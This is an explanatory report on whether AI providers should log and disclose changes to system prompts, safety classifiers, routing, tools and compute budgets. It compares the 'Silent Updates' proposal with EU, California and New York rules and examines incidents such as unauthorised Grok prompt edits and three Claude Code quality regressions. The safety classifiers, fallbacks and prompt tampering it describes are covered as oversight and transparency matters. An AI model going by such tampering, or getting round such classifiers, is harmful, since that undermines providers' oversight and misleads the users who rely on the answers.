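# Disclosing changes to the system around an AI model: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing and tool access

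## What a deployed AI system consists of, and the proposal to disclose changes to it

An AI service such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a trained model and the software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, that a company produces by training. The *provider*, the company that serves the model, adds standing instructions, filters, search, rules for choosing between models, connections to outside tools and limits on computation. These parts form the *deployment layer*, which is everything between the user and the weights that the provider can change without retraining.

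A change to the deployment layer, meaning the system around the model, can alter the answers people get while the model keeps its name. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model name stay constant, but the request router, the safety filters and the logic that picks each next word can change. It says customers who see odd behaviour from a previously stable model should suspect such a change first. Yet most existing duties to report or re-test arise from a new or modified model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a preprint from Pivotal Research and the University of Oxford, proposes that providers also log changes to the deployment layer and disclose them within a fixed time. The easiest way to see what such a log would contain is to follow one request through a system.

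### One request, from message to answer

Suppose someone uploads the source code of a small web shop to a chat app and asks whether the code has any known security holes. The order of the steps that follow varies by product, and some steps run more than once.

The app adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions for the model, before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web and mobile apps do this at the start of every conversation. The prompt gives the model current information, for example about Anthropic's products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually.

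The *tokenizer* then cuts all of this text into tokens, the units (often a word or a piece of one) that a model reads and writes. Providers charge by the token, so the tokenizer affects bills as well as behaviour. When Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, it warned in its *Claude Platform release notes* that the model's tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text. The tokenizer fits slightly awkwardly in the deployment layer, because a model's weights are trained to work with one set of tokens, so a provider can rarely swap the tokenizer without also changing the model.

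The next component is a *safety classifier*, a separate model or rule that screens requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that they check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and search results. For example, scanning source code for vulnerabilities is permitted, but working attack code in the uploaded folder can trigger the classifier regardless of what the user typed.

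A flagged request may then go to a *fallback*, a different and usually less capable model. On Opus 5, a request flagged for offensive cybersecurity goes to the older Opus 4.8. On the more capable Fable 5, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. In both cases the user sees a notice, and the app labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

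Fallback is one kind of *routing policy*, the rule that decides which model or mode answers a request. Routing is often unrelated to safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model.

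Answering the web-shop question probably requires information that the weights do not contain, such as a flaw that someone published last week. *Retrieval* fetches documents or search results and adds them to what the model reads. *Tool access* is the set of outside actions, such as running code or browsing, that the model may take. The two overlap, since a model often searches by calling a search tool. The model writes a request in a set format, the surrounding software carries it out and appends the result, and the model continues. For the web shop, the model might run a short script to list the shop's software libraries and then look each one up.

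How long a model works on a problem depends on the *inference-compute budget*, the amount of computation it may use for an answer. Providers often measure this in reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before it replies. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, the product software picks a default effort level and sends it with the request, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users can choose another level, but most kept the default when Anthropic lowered it.

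The weights produce all the text the model writes, including tool requests. They assign a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens so far, the sampling logic selects a token, and the process repeats. An output classifier can check the answer as it is generated and stop the generation partway.

A refusal can therefore come from several parts of the system. Anthropic's developer documentation describes three cases. A classifier can stop the output midstream, input that fails a validation check can trigger an error message, and the model itself can write a refusal as ordinary text. Only the last is generated by the model's weights. Programmers who use the API (application programming interface, the channel through which other software sends requests) can identify a classifier's refusal because the response includes a refusal marker, the policy area concerned and a short explanation,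 as in Anthropic's example of a declined cybersecurity request. A new model is only one possible reason for a sudden rise in refusals.

### Who can change each part, and how quickly

Different parties control these parts. A *deployer*, a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, normally writes its own system prompt, and Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to API customers. Administrators at a customer organisation control some settings. The table gives a recent change to each component.

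| Component | Who can change it | A recent change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider in its own apps; the deployer in products built on the API | Anthropic added a line on brevity to Claude Code on 16 April 2026 and removed it on 20 April |
| Tokenizer | The provider, as a rule together with a new model | Anthropic shipped a different one with Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 |
| Safety classifier | The provider; a cloud host may add its own | Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, with cloud hosts to follow |
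| Routing policy | The provider; users can switch automatic fallback off, and API customers must set it up themselves | OpenAI described the GPT-5 router in 2025 as under continuous training |
| Retrieval | The provider, the deployer and the customer's administrators | Since 14 October 2026 Anthropic has applied administrators' limits on searchable sites to the agents it hosts |
| Tool access | The provider, the deployer and the customer's administrators | On 7 October 2026 Anthropic restricted which web addresses those agents may open |
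| Inference-compute budget | The provider sets the default; the deployer or user can often override it | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April |
| Model weights | The provider, by further training or compression | Anthropic issues changed weights under a new model name |

The brevity line lasted four days, and complaints can lead a developer to change a safeguard about as quickly. Fable 5 launched with a measure that made the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic said that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week", in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

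Some changes are accidental. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped an update to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. The bug was in how the product managed the conversation history, which does not fit well into any of the table's rows.

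The model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. A *snapshot* is one fixed, uniquely identified version of a served model. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. In its 2025 wording, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic's undated names are also snapshots, so the absence of a date doesn't show whether a name is an alias or a snapshot.

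### The proposal: three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall call a change that escapes notice in this way a *silent update*. In the body of the paper, they define it as a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". Their table of working definitions describes it as any change to behaviour or system without a disclosure that ties it to a named version and an effective date. The second definition is stricter. It has no test of materiality, so even a trivial unannounced change counts. It also requires a more specific disclosure, so a vague blog post about "recent improvements" would not be enough.

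They sort changes into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, including further training and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save computation). The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing policies, inference-compute budgets and tokenizers. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and switching from one model to another mid-session. A fallback therefore belongs to the surface layer, while the classifier and routing rule that produced it belong to the system layer.

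Existing frameworks use the phrase "material change" without defining it in much detail. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing it with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

A *capability trigger* fires when a change moves benchmark results beyond a defined threshold, significantly alters what the system refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability. The provider must then re-evaluate the system in full.

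Under a *drift trigger*, the provider must update its documentation when the system's behaviour on a large, fixed set of prompts changes by more than a calibrated threshold. To measure the change, evaluators might convert the answers into numerical summaries of their meaning and compare the distributions over time, or count how often the system still follows a required output format.

A *component trigger* fires when the provider modifies any of the seven system-layer components listed above. The provider must then log the change and disclose it within a fixed *reporting window*, the time allowed between a starting event and disclosure.

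The brevity line in Claude Code, for example, would have fired the component trigger on 16 April regardless of its effect, because it changed a system prompt. It told the model to keep most final answers under 100 words, which might well have registered as drift if the test prompts included programming work. It is less clear whether the capability trigger would have fired. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, and a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop only afterwards. A rule triggered only by measured harm could have missed this change for as long as it was live.

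The main advantage of the component trigger is that the provider knows when it has edited a prompt or replaced a classifier, without needing a benchmark. The weakness is that outsiders mostly cannot see these components, so the log's accuracy depends on the provider's honesty and record-keeping. Abraham and Bucknall surveyed nine providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the system it serves is the one it tested.

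### What a working rule would have to settle

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and include no figures in their definitions of the triggers. They expect providers to resist parts of the scheme because it adds compliance costs and exposure to audits, and they leave thresholds and reporting windows to negotiation with regulators. Anyone implementing the component trigger would therefore still have several decisions to make.

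The length of the reporting window matters. With a one-week window, the entry for the brevity line could have arrived after Anthropic had already removed the line. The event that starts the window matters just as much. If the window had started when the history-clearing bug shipped, it would have been running before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. The biology classifier on Fable 5 reached Anthropic's own services before it reached the cloud hosts, so that change has more than one plausible deployment date. A router under continuous training has no obvious deployment date.

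The proposal also doesn't specify who would receive the disclosures. "Logged disclosure" could mean a public page, a file for a regulator or a notice to paying customers. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that telling users about every change would overload them and defeat the purpose; a doctor in acute care, for example, has no time to read update notes. They propose disclosing only changes above a threshold and tailoring the disclosure to the person who has to act on it. Their argument is philosophical, illustrated with a medical example, and is a much stronger objection to sending every entry to every user than to keeping a complete log that auditors consult when they need it.

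Read literally, the component trigger applies to any modification, so it covers a corrected typo in a system prompt as well as the removal of a safety filter. Some lower limit seems unavoidable, but a limit based on the size of an edit, or on what the provider expects it to do, would probably have exempted the brevity line from disclosure. That line was two sentences long and looked harmless to the people who tested it.

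Another question is who should file the disclosures. Abraham and Bucknall say that their scheme applies most directly to hosted APIs, where the provider controls deployment, and they leave businesses that modify openly released models to future work. Control can be divided on hosted services too. A deployer can write its own system prompt and configure fallbacks, an administrator can switch off web access, and Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Each of these changes the system the user gets, and the company that trained the model may not know about it. Existing law assigns some duties to providers and deployers, and how much a new log would have to add depends on how far those duties reach.

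## Which changes existing rules cover and which they miss

Abraham and Bucknall justify their component trigger by arguing that current legal obligations "primarily attach to the model artifact", while users deal with the larger system around it. In a caption elsewhere in the paper, they go further and place the obligations at the "model or weight layer". These descriptions are not equivalent, because at least one regulatory text defines a model so broadly that the same weights with a new tool count as a different version of the model.

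One way to test the claim is to take four changes and work out what each rule would require. Suppose the provider of a leading model makes all of them itself:

- It fine-tunes the model slightly, meaning that it trains the existing weights a little further on a few thousand new examples. This takes a thousandth of the computation that went into the original training.
- It edits one line of the system prompt, as Anthropic did when it told Claude Code to keep its answers short.
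- It loosens a safety classifier. The classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above 0.5, and the provider raises that limit to 0.7, so more requests get through.
- It adds a code-execution tool, so a model that could previously only write programs can now run them.

Only the fine-tune alters the weights. If legal duties attached to weights alone, the other three changes could never set one off.

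### The EU's separate rules for models and systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. An AI system is the finished product that people use. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and to give information to companies that build on the model. Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate models that pose *systemic risk*, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act uses that term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

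Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a business that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by the trade news site PYMNTS. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that this is a case-by-case judgement, with a general presumption that the change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

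That threshold is very high. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), the modifier would need to use more than 3.3 × 10²⁵. The small fine-tune in the example uses 10²³, less than 1/300 of that amount. Editing a prompt, changing a classifier setting or adding a tool uses no training computation.

Sources differ somewhat on how firm the threshold is. Law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes it as an "indicative criterion", so a modification that uses little compute but has a dramatic effect could still make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a firmer threshold. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark, and that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

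In any case, the threshold applies only to other companies that modify the model. According to Orrick, any later change the original provider makes to its own model is part of that model's lifecycle and never produces a new model. So none of the four changes would create a new model under the guidelines, including the one that alters the weights, and the provider's existing duties would continue. The guidelines mainly help determine who counts as a provider, and are much less useful for working out when a provider has to report a change.

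Article 25 of the Act concerns high-risk AI systems, which have their own trigger. Abraham and Bucknall conflate that trigger with the compute threshold, which they describe as a test for "substantial modification" under Article 25.

### High-risk systems

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone should get credit. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change can meet this definition without altering the model's weights or involving any training. Any substantial modification requires a new assessment.

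All four changes could meet this test. For example, a company that sells a CV-screening product might add a line to its system prompt telling the model to prefer applicants with unbroken employment. The line could change which applicants the product rejects, and so affect compliance with the Act's requirements on accuracy. If the company had not planned for such a change, the edit would require a new assessment once the high-risk rules apply.

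This is an exception to the claim that duties attach to weights, but a narrow one, because general chat apps and programming assistants are not normally high-risk systems. The company responsible for a high-risk system may also be unaware of a change whose effect it has to judge. For example, the CV-screening company might rent its model from a provider that then loosens a classifier. Article 53 gives the company a right to up-to-date information about the model, but this helps only if the provider treats the classifier as part of what it must document.

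### The EU Code of Practice

The clearest list of events that require a new report is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Providers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though signing is not conclusive proof. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires every signatory to examine four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

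Its opening recitals seem to confirm Abraham and Bucknall's claim, because they limit the chapter to providers of models "and not AI systems". Under the same recital, however, providers should consider the system architecture, the other software that may surround the model and the computing resources available when it runs. The glossary includes access to different tools and different safety measures among the ways that versions of one model can differ, so a provider that adds a code-execution tool creates a new version of the model even if its weights stay the same.

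Before release, a signatory must send a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, explaining why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined", for example because of a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do). The European Commission's text lists three possible causes of such a change: "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Two of the seven components on Abraham and Bucknall's list, tool access and inference compute, are therefore express grounds for an update.

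The glossary doesn't define "materially", and the Code has no equivalent of the one-third threshold here, so whether an update is due depends largely on the details of each change. The small fine-tune counts as further post-training. It requires no update if it only makes the model's tone friendlier, but it does if it makes the model noticeably more willing to help with cyberattacks, however little computation it used.

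Of these changes, the Code most clearly covers adding the code-execution tool, but that would not always lead to an updated report. The Code requires providers to test a model with tools equivalent to those they expect it to have, including planned ones. If the provider tested the model with code execution before launch, its original justification may already cover the tool. If it did not, and the tool materially extends what the model can do, the provider must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the tool.

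The Code covers a loosened classifier less directly. It treats the filtering of inputs and outputs as a safety measure, and the Model Report must describe every such measure and its limitations. But the Code's examples of grounds for updating the report do not include a weaker filter. A weaker filter can instead be grounds for reassessing the provider's *Framework*, the document that sets out how the company manages risk across its models. This applies when a safety measure has become or is likely to become "materially less effective" and that change materially alters a model's systemic risks.

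Whether the classifier change also requires a new Model Report depends on why the provider originally judged the model's risk acceptable. The report has to compare the model's risks with and without safety measures. If the model cannot give much help with biological weapons even without filters, loosening a biology classifier leaves the case for acceptable risk intact. For a more capable model, the classifier may be the main reason the provider considers the risk acceptable, and the same change from 0.5 to 0.7 could undermine that case.

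Each Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A provider could use this list to set a clear threshold in advance, such as the classifier missing more than 2% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Crossing that threshold would then be an explicit ground for an update. The Code doesn't require a number, so a provider could also write a condition too vague to trigger an update.

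The European Commission's Code requires the Model Report to include the full system prompt, but editing the prompt does not in itself require an update to the report. The AI Office would normally see the new text when the provider next updates the report for another reason. Providers update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Claude Code's brevity line lasted four days, so even regular updates would probably not have captured it. The Commission's Code also refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, though a company that runs a chat app and a programming product may have several.

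The six-month rule catches some changes that the event-based rule does not. A provider can skip the regular update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances "have not changed". Because this exception omits the word "materially", read literally it is unavailable to a provider that adds even a minor new tool. The provider could still skip the update on another ground, such as the imminent release of a more capable model.

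The Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they choose and justify. Its suggested ways of defining these points include user access, inference compute and affordances. A provider could therefore commit to a quick round of tests every time it adds a tool, but it would not have to tell anyone each time it ran them.

Each updated Model Report must contain a changelog, but this records how and why the report has changed, not the history of the deployed system. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the provider publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Neither document would do much to help a researcher explain a sudden rise in refusals.

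### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has a much shorter trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A *frontier model* is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

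California did not define "substantially modified". Each *large frontier developer*, a company with annual revenues above $500 million including its affiliates, must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The company thus writes the test that determines when it must report. Smaller frontier developers have the same basic duty to publish a transparency report, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they have no stated test for what counts as "substantially modified".

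SB 53's definitions give some support to the view that a new tool or a different system prompt could produce a "modified version" of the model. The law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that works out how to generate outputs from its inputs, and it defines a model weight separately. The legislature could therefore have used the term "model weight" if it had wanted the reporting duty to depend on weights alone.

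The rest of the text supports a narrower reading. The law treats a frontier model as something a developer trains, which doesn't describe a system prompt. It defines deployment as making the model available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which suggests that the other software is not part of the model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm. The narrower reading therefore seems better, although a developer can adopt a broader one in its framework.

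A company has little reason to promise a new transparency report after every added tool. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the promise would create a legal duty. The law firm summary *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) notes that penalties can reach $1 million per violation. A competitor with a narrower test for when to publish a new report would not take on that liability.

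The safety framework, which must describe how the developer applies measures against catastrophic risk, provides an indirect check on the loosened classifier. If the developer promised a certain standard of filtering in the framework, lowering that standard could breach it even though no new transparency report was due. The developer could rewrite the framework first, but it would have to publish any material change with a justification. Whether outsiders learn that the classifier was loosened therefore depends on how specific the original promise was.

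Under SB 53's compute rule, a small fine-tune can turn a model into a frontier model, because the rule counts the original training together with "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is just below the threshold. Fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2% more, brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Computation spent answering users does not count, so a provider could let the model reason ten times as long on each question without changing its legal status.

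New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's phrase about a substantially modified version and also leaves large developers to explain how they apply it. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires them to do so "in detail".

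The amendments removed some broader provisions. Cooley reports that the original law would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban might have covered a model whose provider had removed its classifiers. The original law also included models made by *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a more powerful one, but the final version dropped them. If a provider's router starts sending more questions to a small distilled model, that model may not count as a frontier model under either state's law, even though the user is still using the same product.

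Unlike California's law, New York's Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement it. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's list of examples does not include component changes, but it is not exhaustive. The office could probably define "substantially modified" by regulation, and might be able to require a change log without a new statute. Both state laws face some uncertainty because the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws.

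### The four changes compared

The table covers a provider that is large enough for each law to apply and whose model has systemic risk under EU law. For comparison, the final row shows Abraham and Bucknall's proposed component trigger.

| Rule | Small fine-tune | One-line prompt edit | Loosened classifier | New code-execution tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: is it a new model? | No | No | No | No |
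| EU Code: is a new Model Report due? | Yes, if capabilities or tendencies change materially | Rarely; the new text goes into the next update | Yes, if the case for acceptable risk depends on the classifier | Yes, if the effect is material and earlier tests did not cover it |
| EU high-risk rules: is a new assessment due? | Yes, if unplanned and compliance or purpose changes | Same test | Same test | Same test |
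| California and New York: is a transparency report due? | Only if it meets the developer's own test | Almost certainly not | Probably not, but it may breach the safety framework | Unclear; probably not unless the developer's test includes tools |
| Proposed component trigger: is a log entry due? | No; the other two triggers may apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The component trigger would miss the fine-tune because its list of components does not include the weights. Abraham and Bucknall rely on their capability and drift triggers to catch such changes, but both apply only when a change has a measured effect. A fine-tune too small to change the test results would therefore meet none of the three triggers. A regulator that adopted only the component trigger, perhaps because it is the simplest to apply, would need a separate rule for changes to the weights.

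### How far the claim holds

Disclosure duties attach to the model most clearly in California and New York. Both states' laws use the amount of training computation to determine which models are covered, and both require a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, contact details and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. None of the required items covers the system prompt, the router or the tools.

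One part of these laws applies specifically to weights. Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, and the first category is unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. If an intruder instead rewrote the system prompt and someone was hurt just as seriously, the developer would have to report it only if it fitted another category, such as loss of control over the model or harm on a catastrophic scale.

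California also has a law with a broader trigger. According to the official summary of SB 53, hosted by the California news organisation CalMatters, an earlier statute on training data applies to "a substantial modification to a generative artificial intelligence system or service". A change to the deployment layer, such as a new tool or classifier, could plausibly qualify. But the statute requires the developer to publish documentation only about its training data, so the developer would not have to describe the change itself.

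In the EU, the Code can require a provider to reassess a model because of a new tool or a larger compute budget, and the high-risk rules apply to the whole system, so the claim is too strong there. Abraham and Bucknall are right that most of these triggers depend on words like "material", and that the Commission's compute threshold misses most deployment-layer changes. But they pay less attention to how much of the deployment layer the Code already includes in a provider's risk assessment.

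The more important limit in the EU may be that the rules are aimed at catastrophic risks. The brevity line in Claude Code had no obvious bearing on biological weapons or loss of control, so it would not have required a new Model Report. Nor would a router change that sends more people to a weaker model, or a search change that makes answers less accurate, though such changes matter to users and to researchers trying to reproduce a result.

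The benefits of a component log would therefore depend on where the provider is regulated. For an EU provider that has signed the Code, logging dangerous tools and weakened classifiers would partly duplicate existing work. The log would mainly add faster disclosure, dated entries and wider access. For a provider regulated only by US states, the same log would cover changes that may otherwise leave no official record. In both places, most entries would describe ordinary changes that no regulator currently asks about, and supporters need to justify logging them on grounds other than catastrophic risk.

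### Why legislators count models

SB 53 contains some indirect evidence of why its drafters chose the model as the unit. California's Department of Technology must regularly recommend updates to the law's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple that decision is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are for future revisions rather than the original definitions, but training computation fits them well. A developer plans a large training run and can estimate its size in advance. Somebody pays for the run, and it produces a named model.

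The developer is also easy to identify. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. New York requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and to renew it whenever the model's ownership changes. A similar register of deployment layers would be much harder to compile, because several parties may each control part of a layer and a single model may run inside thousands of products.

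Legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies. SB 53's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the European Commission's FAQ presents the one-third threshold as a way to balance regulation with innovation. If every prompt edit legally counted as creating a new model, a shop that customised a chatbot could take on the duties of the company that trained the underlying model.

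These are good reasons for using the model to decide *who* must follow the rules, but weaker reasons for using it to decide *which changes* those companies must report. Once a law has identified a large developer, it can require that developer to record changes to its own prompts and classifiers without placing any duty on the shop. California's planned reviews may not cover this, because the law lists three definitions for the department to examine (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer), and "substantially modified" is not among them.

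By the same criteria, a component trigger is predictable and simple to apply, but hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders can often estimate roughly how much computation went into a large model from its size, its training data and the hardware used to train it, but they have no comparable way to count the edits to a prompt they cannot see.

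## Components that shape what the model reads and how much it computes

Whether ordinary changes deserve a log entry depends largely on how much they alter the answers people get. Abraham and Bucknall surveyed what providers publish and could not inspect system prompts or routing from outside, so their results don't establish how large these effects are. The best evidence comes from providers that investigated their own failures, since they can see which component changed. This evidence is strong for system prompts, compute budgets and *context handling* (how a product stores, shortens and resends the conversation so far), thinner for retrieval and tool access, and almost nonexistent for tokenizers. The proposed list of components omits context handling.

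### System prompts

The model reads the system prompt in every conversation, so one edit can reach all of a product's users at once, whatever they are asking about. A well-known failure involved Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to make it give "a specific response on a political topic". In replies to unrelated questions, Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which journalists, courts and human rights groups dispute. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that one user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and another had asked for a baseball player's salary history.

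xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes. The company restored the earlier prompt, and according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* the fault was over within a few hours.

The edit may also have affected answers on other subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the temporary prompt had told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general. This evidence is weak because the text of that prompt came from Grok itself, and Grok gave the Holocaust answer a day after the edit, when the original fault had apparently ended. xAI did not say whether the edit and the answer were connected.

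xAI had blamed a similar edit three months earlier. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval. After xAI removed the instruction, The Decoder reports, Grok's answers to the same questions stayed milder than before. In tests that April, it still no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some adjustment of the model's output. A change in what Grok's searches returned could have had the same effect. A complete history of Grok's prompts would therefore have explained the answers in May, but probably not those in April.

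System prompts are still the strongest candidate on the list. They are short texts, every edit has an exact before and after, and xAI showed that publishing them is practical when it put Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub. The two Grok incidents suggest that the software that serves the prompt would have to create the log entry. A log that staff fill in after approving a change would have missed both edits, because nobody approved them.

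### Three changes to Claude Code

The problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, in March and April 2026 were much harder to recognise than the Grok problem of 14 May, which was obvious to anyone using it. Users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become less capable, and on 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. None of them affected the model weights or the API, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

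| Change | Period in 2026 | Models affected | Notice to users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | A dialog in the product gave the reason |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | None; Anthropic did not know about the bug |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | None mentioned in Anthropic's account |

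Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort setting, but most people stayed on medium. It eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

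The bug, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle, came from an attempt to save computation. Claude Code temporarily stores recently processed text in a cache so that the next request takes less computation. After a long break, the cached copy is gone and the system has to process the whole history again, so Anthropic wanted to shorten that history first.

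Because of the bug, each later request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning behind its current step. The constant deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. An unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed the bug even when testing the public version.

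The change that contained the bug was deliberate, so Anthropic could have logged on 26 March that Claude Code now cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, even without knowing that anything had gone wrong. A user who returned from lunch to find that Claude Code seemed forgetful would then have had a likely cause to investigate. This works only if the log covers changes to context handling.

The length limit was the brevity line described earlier, which also limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic wrote it for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordier than its predecessor, and released both on 16 April, so anyone who switched models that day got new weights and a new prompt together. To separate their effects, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt and reran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the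 new model alone could not have caused it.

The 3% figure is only modest evidence. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or say how many others showed no drop, and it says the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Most prompt edits probably matter less. After similar complaints in 2025, OpenAI tested two months of prompt changes to Codex, its programming product. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that those changes had not contributed to any decline.

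The three changes were confusing partly because they affected different users at different times. The lower effort setting and the bug overlapped for nearly two weeks, and the length limit followed after a gap of several days. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own staff and tests did not reproduce the problems.

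Outsiders could measure some of the effects. In an audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code earlier and with less research, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Such an audit can more easily show when behaviour changed than why.

A public log would have given users like Laurenzo a short list of possible causes. They might still not have found the answer quickly, since Anthropic needed weeks even with full access to its own records. A commenter quoted by InfoQ made a simpler argument for logging prompt changes, in response to benchmarks that Anthropic had published using an older prompt: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed." Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it has built tools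 to make those changes easier to review and audit. It will therefore already have most of the information a log needs.

### Compute budgets

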